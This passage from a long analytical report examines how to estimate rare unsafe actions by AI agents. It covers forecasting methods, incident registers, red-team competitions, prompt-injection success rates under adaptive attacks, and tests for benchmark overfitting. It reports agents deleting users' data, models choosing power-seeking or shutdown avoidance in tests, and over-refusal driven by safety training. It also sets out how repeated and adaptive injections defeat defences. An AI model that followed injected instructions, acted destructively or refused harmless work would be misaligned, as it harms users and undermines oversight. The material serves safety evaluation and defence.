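| 1 in 1,000 | 3,700 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,900 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.7 million | 1 |

Someone who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which reduces the requirement to about 30,000 failure-free runs for a limit of one in 10,000 and 3 million for one in a million. A single failure raises the requirement for a two-sided limit of one in 10,000 to about 55,700 runs.

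This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent samples of the tasks the agent will meet in use. Repeating 50 tasks a thousand times gives 50,000 runs but still covers only 50 tasks, and small differences between tasks can greatly change how often an agent fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make the new wording more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that the chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

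### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Few developers can afford millions of clean agent runs for every kind of harm, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from small tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the fact that a safe answer can be a near miss. For each test query they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They then convert it into a score,

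ψ = −log(−log p),

and find that the highest score among n queries grows roughly in line with the logarithm of n:

ψ_max(n) ≈ α + β log n.

They fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

One comparison used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000. In tests where users sought instructions for dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This fell to 72% across a wider range of settings. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

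Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, which is closer to what agents do. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for different applications and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved, for example, seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a model that answers these questions correctly may still do the wrong thing with a command line. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from a 50-run suite to the 200 million runs in the illustrative example would take more than six.

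Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm for a single query by importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. This version produces harmful answers often enough to study. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With k answers x₁ to x_k from the unsafe version, the estimate is

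(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p_original(xᵢ) / p_unsafe(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is a hundred times more likely than the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts for a hundredth. The results matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

The same study shows how much a single attempt per task can miss. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked once. With 10,000 samples per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%.

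All of these experiments used exchanges of one question and one answer, and the method needs access to the model's parameters. For an agent, the tester must multiply the importance weights for all the steps and also simulate how users and tools respond. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a problem that seems particularly serious for long runs. If the unsafe version rarely produces some of the failures that the original model can produce, those few cases get very large importance weights and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses.

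None of these methods can make up for a missing kind of task. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that forecasts may be wrong when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Deployment simulation, which replays past usage with a new model, uses more realistic inputs, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method loses resolution for sufficiently rare events.

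### Which incidents people report

The reporting factor, r, is the hardest to estimate because unreported incidents leave no public trace. It must vary widely between kinds of failure. A founder whose customers lose their bookings has a strong reason to post about it. A developer whose agent overwrites an afternoon's work probably just restores the files, and if an agent corrupts a few records, perhaps nobody notices. Public reports are therefore likely to overrepresent sudden, visible losses that make a good story.

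Companies also choose what to disclose, which skews collections such as METR's. And r can change over time, and if it doubles, so does the count. After a famous deletion, users may realise that their own accidents are newsworthy and journalists may look for more, but the twentieth similar case may get no coverage.

Incident registers help organize this material, but adding their totals together can count the same incident twice. For example, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both have entries on Summer Yue's inbox.

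The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation that doesn't sell agent security products. Its monitor links each event to news articles and separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it might have. However, an AI system writes the summaries and classifications, and the OECD says they don't represent its official views. The entry on PocketOS calls the company a "rental management platform" and files the event under real estate, though PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. A count of incidents by industry based on the monitor's classifications would include this error.

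Security vendors also run registers. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* has stricter published rules than one might expect from a vendor. Each record needs a source that the company has retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. Records that rest only on secondary sources are labeled "medium confidence". A case counts as realized harm only if a real party suffered real consequences, so a researcher's successful attack on a live system can be recorded as a demonstration instead. Cyera advertises 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, more than four times the number in METR's catalogue. This difference is not evidence that incidents rose fourfold, because the two collections have different purposes and entry rules.

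Both companies sell security for AI systems, and Cyera's products include one called Agent Guardian. A long list of alarming incidents helps sell such products, so a vendor has a reason to include borderline cases and describe them dramatically. The individual records may still be accurate, and a vendor's record with a checkable quotation can be better evidence than an automatic summary from a neutral body. The safest way to study a trend is to use one register whose rules have stayed the same, keep only the cases with realized harm, remove duplicates, and check which model and harness were involved. Changes in r would still affect the results, because no register can correct for them.

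### What a rise in incidents says about the model

Comparing two periods, the formula gives

p₂/p₁ = (I₂/I₁) ÷ [(N₂/N₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (u₂/u₁) × (r₂/r₁)].

A rise in incidents suggests a less safe model only if it exceeds the combined growth of the terms in the square brackets. Codex had under 1 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Dong. If the August figure of 20 million is comparable, incidents could have increased twentyfold even if the agent behaved the same way on each run, and by more if each user also ran more tasks. If the other factors stayed constant, a fivefold rise over those months would suggest a safer model. Five times as many people would still have a loss to report, which matters to regulators and to anyone deciding whether to give an agent access to live data.

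Incident counts are much more informative when the number of exposed runs is known. Since u and r can't be greater than 1, dividing confirmed incidents by exposed runs gives a rough minimum for the unsafe-action rate. Suppose a developer states that its agent makes a particular destructive mistake once in a million exposed runs, and users report 20 verified cases in 2 million. At the stated rate, we would expect at most 2 reported cases. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so either the developer's figure is wrong or it doesn't apply to real use. An absence of public incidents, however, is only weak evidence of a low unsafe-action rate, because r may be tiny.

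Comparing two models that run in the same harness during the same weeks is also more informative than comparing two periods. Users, safeguards and press attention are then roughly the same for both models, so a model with half the runs and 90% of the incidents is probably less safe. The comparison is still somewhat biased against the newer model, because people may try it on harder tasks and journalists may give its mistakes more attention. It also requires the number of runs for each model, but the public figures for Codex count users of the whole product.

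## Weighing what external red teams and outside testers find

Red teams and outside testers can count every attempted attack, including the failures, so they can report a success rate, which lists of incidents can't provide. Their results also tend to look much worse than benchmark scores. In two large public competitions, in 2025 and 2026, participants successfully attacked every model. Anyone who takes these worse results as a sign that developers fitted their training to the benchmarks first has to account for how differently red teams work.

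### How a red team's result differs from a suite score

Red teamers read what the agent did, change the attack and try again, so their attacks become increasingly specific to that model. They may also count a scenario as broken after a single success, however many attempts failed before it, whereas a benchmark suite often runs each case only once.

The same data can give a reassuring number or an alarming one. In the 2026 competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of their attempts. They still found at least one working attack for 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours they were trying to cause, or 35%. The success rate per attempt is closer to what a benchmark suite reports, but the share of behaviours with a working attack matters more to someone whose agent will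 face a persistent attacker.

A red-team result means little without the number of attempts, what the attackers knew about the agent, and some idea of how skilled they were.

### From one attempt to a hundred

The arithmetic behind a perfect test score also applies to a series of attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

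1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an agent resists 99% of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that it resists all 100 attempts in a campaign is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At least one attack would succeed in the other 63% of such campaigns.

This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of earlier attempts. Real tests rarely meet either condition.

The formula overestimates the share of scenarios broken because some are much harder to break than others. Suppose 10 scenarios out of 100 break in 10% of attempts and the other 90 never do. The average rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on each scenario will break only the ten weak ones, so the share is 10%, not the 63% given by the formula. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially on any single problem,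 but the average of that chance over many problems usually shrinks much more slowly.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the success rates of different requests with a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β. Under this assumption, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts shrinks only in proportion to N^(−α). With α = 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve that share. The simple formula remains correct if every attempt goes to a new, randomly chosen request.

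Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who improves after each failure will do better than the formula predicts from the first attempt.

Three sets of results show how far off the formula can be. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports running five attacks 25 times each against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that hosted both competitions. In *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the AI company Perplexity and two universities tested browser agents on 1,024 tasks. They started each task with an injection from their benchmark, which takes most of its injections from real websites, and revised it after each failure, making up to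 64 attempts per task.

| Test and model | First attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |

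(The 63% for Opus 4.5 matches the worked example only by coincidence, since it starts from a rate nearly five times as high.)

Most observed figures are lower than predicted, presumably because some tasks were much harder than others. GPT-5.5 did much worse than predicted because the revised injections worked better on it than the originals. Compounding a published average rate therefore doesn't produce a reliable forecast. Readers don't need the formula if a tester reports the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

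### What the public competitions found

The first competition, run by Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, took place in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Some attacks used the user's chat messages and others used injected text. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model for each behaviour the organisers had chosen.

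The 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts amount to 3.4%, but the paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7%. It calculates that rate per user session, and a session can contain many attempts, which probably explains the difference. Injected text had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

The same paper reports that nearly all agents break their rules for most behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. That result comes from 4,700 attacks that the organisers had picked from the successful ones. It shows how quickly an attacker can succeed with proven attacks, and one starting from nothing would need many more attempts.

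The 2026 competition covered only injected text. Dziemian and colleagues reported 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 successes. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants attacked successfully on all 37 behaviours. The overall rate of 3.2% is close to the previous year's 3.4%, but the rules and models had changed too much for this to show a trend.

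Participants in 2026 saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type, in which the agent has a single turn to respond. They also warn that effort was uneven and that a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The model ranking is more trustworthy than the rates because most models attracted a similar number of attackers and the order stayed largely stable throughout the competition.

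After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A low success rate for attacks taken from a weaker model is therefore poor evidence that a model resists attacks well.

Attacks collected in this way soon become another fixed test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition platform now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The organisers of the 2026 competition had shared with developers the attacks that targeted their models, to support robustness research. The low rates might come from better general resistance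 or from training on those attacks, and a score on the collected attacks can't distinguish the two.

### Known attacks and new ones on the same tasks

The most direct comparison for detecting overfitting keeps the tasks and the model fixed and changes only the attacks. CAISI published one in January 2025, using an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. That model is long out of date, but the comparison's design is still one of the clearest. The upgraded model resisted earlier attacks significantly better than its predecessor. CAISI and British red teamers then developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on the rest. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they weren't designed for.

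CAISI measured the new attacks on tasks that the red team had not used to develop them. The 81% therefore reflects attacks that worked on this model in general, rather than ones picked because they happened to work on those tasks.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere took a similar approach to testing 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against MetaSecAlign, a model that Meta had trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The researchers also held an online contest with more than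 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated attack broke 69% of them.

Nasr and colleagues argue that the fixed sets of attacks are so small that defences built around them are at high risk of overfitting. They also argue that defences with near-zero scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

Later work finds gaps of very different sizes between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested three of the same defences, including MetaSecAlign. Fixed attacks had low success rates against all three, and adaptive attacks reached at most 50.0%, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% or more against each. The setups weren't identical, but an adaptive attack's success rate clearly depends on the attacker as well as the defence.

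In *AutoDojo* (2026), the gap is much smaller. When a filter protected DeepSeek-v4-Pro, none of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 8.2% of newly generated ones. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, a drop few users would accept.

Adaptive attacks did no better than standard ones against Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's tool calls from outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) measured a success rate of 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for adaptive ones. A limit on tool calls would plausibly be less sensitive to an attack's wording than a trained model is. But the study used a single hand-made attack on one weak model, and it acknowledges that the attack may have been poor.

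The browser agent results are the most useful for recent models because they show how little we may learn from a score on known attacks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across seven agents.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, attacks that change data or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
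| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

GPT-5.5 ranks best in the first column, with Kimi K2 close behind and Sonnet 5 well back. After revision, Sonnet 5 is the most robust of the seven models and Kimi K2 is the least. The last column excludes attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, so it is the best column to compare with incidents in which an agent did something harmful.

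### When a failure points to fitting

A model that gives in to 1% of known attacks and 1% of new ones resists both equally well. But a suite that tries each case once will show a failure rate of about 1%, while a red team that makes 100 independent attempts per case and counts any success will show about 63%. A gap between the two results is informative only if both sides made a similar effort or the reader can correct for the difference.

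Chen and colleagues publish enough data to correct roughly for the number of attempts. If every attempt on GPT-5.5 had succeeded at the original injections' rate of 0.49%, 64 attempts could have broken it on at most 64 × 0.49%, or about 31%, of the tasks. Attackers broke it on 65%, so the revised injections must have worked considerably better than the originals. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could explain the rise from 2% to 31%. These results are some evidence that GPT-5.5's resistance depends on the form of the known attacks, but hardly any evidence of this for Sonnet 5.

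Even for GPT-5.5, this isn't proof, because the revised injections were tailored to the model as well as new. Tailoring would presumably help even against a model that had never encountered the originals.

Attacking an earlier model with the same effort would provide a baseline. Calculating the excess gain defined at the start, (s₀ − s₁) − (n₀ − n₁), requires the success rates of known (s) and new (n) attacks on both the old (0) and new (1) models. CAISI gives s₁ = 11% and n₁ = 81% but not n₀, the rate at which equally well-developed new attacks would have hijacked the older Claude. If n₀ was also 81%, none of the improvement carried over to new attacks, and if it was 100%, 19 points did. Most of the comparisons between known and new attacks don't include n₀.

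A large gap also doesn't show how a defence came to fit the known attacks. Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change only the text the model receives and involve no training. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. The defences' developers may have chosen wording that did well on the usual tests, which would be overfitting by selection. Or the defences may stop simple attacks for sound reasons and fail against better ones.

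With these reservations, if a model resists known attacks but fails against new ones of the same kind that take similar effort, part of its score probably comes from fitting to the known attacks. This can happen without training on the suite itself. Failing only when the attacker is much stronger or tries far more often isn't evidence of such fitting, since any model with a failure rate above zero would do the same.

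Kurakin and colleagues provide a current example of the second case. They had groups of AI agents search for injections in 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 attempts per task. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so a model couldn't pass by recognising that an action was dangerous. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model resisted the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon itself.

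| Model under attack | Held for 150 attempts | Held for the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

When the three Flash models were the attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in all 100 tasks for 150 attempts. Its score is therefore 100%, 87% or 66%, depending on the attacker and how long the attack lasts. The failures appeared only as the attacker improved and the budget grew, so the gap between failing 34% of tasks and a near-perfect suite score need not indicate overfitting.

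The table is also evidence that some of the progress on prompt injection is real. When attackers made the same effort and searched for new attacks each time, Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the earlier Flash models, though differences in general ability, rather than safety training, may explain this. The three open-weight models at the bottom failed in more than 90% of tasks even against the weakest attacker. That isn't evidence that they were fitted to known attacks unless we also know that they pass those attacks.

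These are a developer's results about its own models, so they are not fully independent. They also don't measure what a customer would experience, because the defences outside the model were switched off. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts.

### What defenders can fairly reply

People who build defences can answer that fixed suites were never meant to measure the worst case. A fixed suite takes few resources to run, gives every agent the same test, and catches old weaknesses that return in a new model. It can also resemble what an agent meets every day, since most of the original injections in the browser test came from real websites and they rarely worked. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, limits its claims to attacks written without knowledge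 of the defended model and calls resistance to adaptive attackers a separate, open question. The paper also reports an adaptive attack that mostly failed, but declines to count that failure as evidence of robustness.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo as a dynamic framework that others could extend, and CAISI's red team did extend it. Developers and researchers who run only the attacks that came with it have turned it into a static test.

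A developer can fairly reply that a red team's new attacks fall outside its benchmark if its safety claim is as narrow as the test. For example, a developer who reports that 0.2% of known injections succeeded is making a true and useful claim. But if the developer cites that figure as a reason to let an agent with access to the company's email read any website, new attacks count fully against the claim, because attackers can also revise their web pages.

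### Outside tests of misuse and of ordinary work

Some outside testers measure an attacker's effort in money. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four models in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

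| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably above $14,000 |

A price is a sensible unit for a red-team result because it includes the effort. But FAR.AI's leaderboard concerns misuse: whether a malicious user can get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two strongest models on the leaderboard, yet its rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's own simulation was about six times its predecessor's. The two results don't conflict, since a user who loses files to an agent hasn't tried to jailbreak it. FAR.AI also describes the leaderboard as a floor, because it tried only some of the possible attacks, and says that an expert could find many more ways in.

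*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which also concerns misuse, tested two recent models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models checked every apparent success. Known, fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. The tested models may have been fitted to known methods, or the adaptive attacks may have worked better because more effort went into them.

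For accidents like the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, the closest outside test is the one by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes, which used ordinary office tasks and no attacker. Baek and colleagues report that one of three unnamed models met about 84% of the safety criteria on the six Korean scenarios in the Korean institute's setup, but only 40% of its runs were fully safe, whether or not the agent did the job properly. Only 20% of its runs were both fully correct and fully safe. Across all models, scenarios and setups, that share ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%.

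The drop from 84% to 40% again arises mostly because each run gives the agent several chances to fail. Each run had about six safety criteria. If the agent met each one independently with probability 0.838, it would meet all six in 0.838⁶, or about 35%, of runs. So an agent can handle most sensitive data correctly and still mishandle some of it in most runs.

Institutes in Singapore and Korea ran the same scenarios on the same models, using software they had built separately. On the Singaporean scenarios, one model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's setup and 35.0% in Korea's. A developer's suite score and an outside tester's result could easily differ by that much without any overfitting. The tasks test whether agents leak data but not whether they delete it. Because the institutes don't name the models, nobody can compare these results with the models' scores on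 other suites.

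## Testing for overfitting directly

In the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that agents or their training pipelines "may implicitly overfit to known test distributions", especially when developers use a benchmark repeatedly to guide their work. They recommend hidden test sets and regular replacement of test items. The passage cites HarmBench, a 2024 framework for automated red teaming, but reports no measurement of overfitting. The warning is plausible, but only an experiment can show whether a particular model's score is inflated.

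The table lists six tests for this, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it needs | Who can run it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for test items | The training data | The developer | It misses paraphrases, similar material and selection |
| Compare public with held-out items | Items the developer has never seen | The suite's makers | The two sets may differ in difficulty, and they share a style |
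| Reword tasks while keeping their meaning | Access to the model | Anyone | The new wording may be harder |
| Write new tasks of matched difficulty | The old and new models | Anyone, while the old model is available | Difficulty is hard to match |
| Compare a model before and after safety training, on suites used and not used in it | Both versions, and a list of what the training used | The developer, or anyone for some open-weight models | Other training may have changed too |
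| Vary the amount of suite-like training data | Several training runs | The developer, or outsiders with small models | Small experiments may not predict production models |

### The estimate and the sample it needs

The quantity to estimate is again the excess gain, from the unsafe-action rates on the suite (s) and on new, matched tasks (n), before (0) and after (1) training:

E = (s₀ − s₁) − (n₀ − n₁).

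Suppose a tester runs the old and new versions of an agent once on each of 400 suite tasks and 400 new tasks (all figures invented):

| | Old model, unsafe runs | New model, unsafe runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 15 points |
| New tasks | 80 of 400 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 5 points |

The excess gain is 10 percentage points. If the four counts are independent and each set has m tasks, the standard error is

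√(V/m), where V = s₀(1 − s₀) + s₁(1 − s₁) + n₀(1 − n₀) + n₁(1 − n₁).

That comes to 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 16.9. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

With only 100 tasks in each set and the same percentages, the interval runs from −3.8 to 23.8. The result is inconclusive because this range includes both zero, which would mean no overfitting, and an excess of 15 points, which would mean that none of the improvement carried over.

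For an 80% chance of detecting a true excess E at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about 7.85 × V / E² tasks. If the rate on the suite falls from 20% to 5% and the new tasks also start at 20%, the requirements are:

| True excess gain | Final rate on new tasks | Tasks needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | 390 |
| 5 points | 10% | 1,440 |
| 3 points | 8% | 3,850 |

Even AgentDojo's 629 test cases can therefore reveal only a fairly large excess.

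Testers can get a more precise estimate from a small suite by comparing the two models task by task, because both tend to fail the same tasks. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose the new model failed only tasks that the old one had also failed. The interval then narrows to between 1.8 and 18.2, which is enough for the tester to draw a conclusion. This calculation is impossible when developers publish only overall rates.

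### What can imitate overfitting

A positive excess gain can also come from differences between the two sets of tasks. Suppose the new tasks are easier, and the old model fails on 4% of them and the new model on 1%. Failures have fallen by three quarters, as they did on the suite, but the excess gain is 15 − 3 = 12 points, because the gain on the new tasks could not have exceeded 4 points. Testers should therefore choose new tasks on which the old model fails about as often as on the suite, and report the proportional fall as well as the difference in points.

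The choice of tasks can distort the result. If testers keep the new tasks that the *new* model failed in a trial run, some of those failures will have been bad luck, and the model will look worse than it is. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a suite of harms by coding agents, reduces this problem by testing agents that were not used to build the tasks. About half of the harms involve deleting, wiping or truncating data, so the tasks may be useful for following up users' reports of deleted files.

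Over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests, can look like overfitting when the suite and the new tasks have different scoring rules. For example, the suite might count every refusal as safe, while a run on the new tasks is safe only if the agent finishes the job without harm. A model that merely refuses more often will then improve on the suite but not on the new tasks, even if its developer has never seen the suite. Safety training can easily increase refusals. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained search agents to be safe, and a version trained without a reward for helpfulness refused more than twice as often on 300 prompts that test for over-refusal.

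One way to detect this is to pair every harmful task with a similar harmless one, as *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) does throughout its benchmark. In one harmful task, the agent must find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order, while in the harmless version it must find the consular office and report a lost passport. If refusals also rise on the harmless tasks, at least part of the improvement comes from excessive caution.

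Judges can create an excess gain too. Let a be the share of unsafe runs that the judge flags, and b the share of safe runs that it flags by mistake. If these shares stay the same for both models, then

measured gain = (a − b) × true gain.

Suppose the true rate of unsafe runs falls from 20% to 10% on both sets, and the judge makes no mistakes on the suite but misses half the unsafe runs on the new tasks. The measured gain is then 10 points on the suite and 5 on the new tasks, a 5-point difference without any overfitting. This could easily happen if someone tuned the judge's instructions on the suite. Judges also mislabel refusals. In one case from *SafeSearch*, the rubric counted an answer as a refusal although it offered safe alternatives and was arguably helpful. The best protection against these errors is for people to label a sample of runs from both models on both sets.

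### Leaked items and AgentHarm's private tasks

A developer can search its training data for passages from a benchmark suite. A match shows that the model could have learned from the passage, but not that it did. If the search finds nothing, that rules out only verbatim copies, and the developer may still have trained on similar scenarios or picked the model version with the best score.

AgentHarm's repository contains a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognise the files and filter them out of training data. The string also gives outsiders a limited test, because a model that can complete it has probably trained on a file that contained it. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who made the benchmark, doubt that memorising the tasks and grading code would help a model much, but a model that recognises a harmful task only has to refuse it to score well.

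AgentHarm keeps part of its benchmark private. Its 110 base tasks each come in four versions: detailed or open-ended, with or without a hint about which tool to call first. Of the resulting 440 tasks, 44 are for validation, 264 are public and 132 are private. The private tasks have never gone through a public API, because a developer that logs its API traffic could then collect them. This limits which models anyone can test on them.

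The paper reports both public and private results for seven models, with no jailbreak:

| Model | Refusals, public | Refusals, private | Harm score, public | Harm score, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 2.3% | 62.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 17.4% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 49.2% | 48.4% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1% | 64.4% | 20.7% | 26.1% |
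| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 66.7% | 14.4% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 73.5% | 13.5% | 12.0% |

All four Claude models refused considerably less often on the private tasks. Leakage of the published tasks can't be the reason, because all seven models are older than the benchmark. The private tasks may be less obviously harmful, or the difference may be noise.

The judge may also have contributed, since the overall harm scores hardly differ. When the judge did not record a refusal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average harm score of 91.0% on public tasks but only 37.4% on private ones. So in many of the additional runs that counted as "not refused", the model did little of what the user wanted, and it may have stopped partway. The judge's instructions also asked whether the whole response was only a refusal, so a refusal mixed with other text might not have counted.

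The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a real example of a difference that may be too small to call. It refused about 225 of the 264 public tasks and 97 of the 132 private ones, a gap of 11.7 points. If all the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3.1 to 20.4. But the four versions of a task are very similar, and a model that refuses one will often refuse the others. If ρ is the correlation between versions, m tasks carry as much information as

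m / (1 + 3ρ)

independent ones. In the extreme case of ρ = 1, there are effectively 66 public and 33 private tasks, and the interval runs from −5.6 to 29.0. The right interval lies somewhere between the two.

These results are most useful as a baseline. A later Claude model would show signs of leakage only if its refusal rate were more than 12 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, because a 12-point gap existed before the tasks were public. Few published scores allow this comparison. Li, Fung and colleagues, for example, report AgentHarm results for 2026 models on 50 tasks, all public. Even scores on the public part may refer to different tasks, since *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes AgentHarm as 176 cases in eight categories of harm, while the original paper describes 264 public tasks and eleven categories.

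A private set by the same team can also fail to reveal overfitting to the suite's style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this effect in classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. Its metric was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when random items from every dataset were held back for testing than when a whole dataset was. Between 28% and 44% of the features that mattered most were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. A classifier is much simpler than an agent, but an agent could learn a suite's style in the same way.

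### Rewording the tasks

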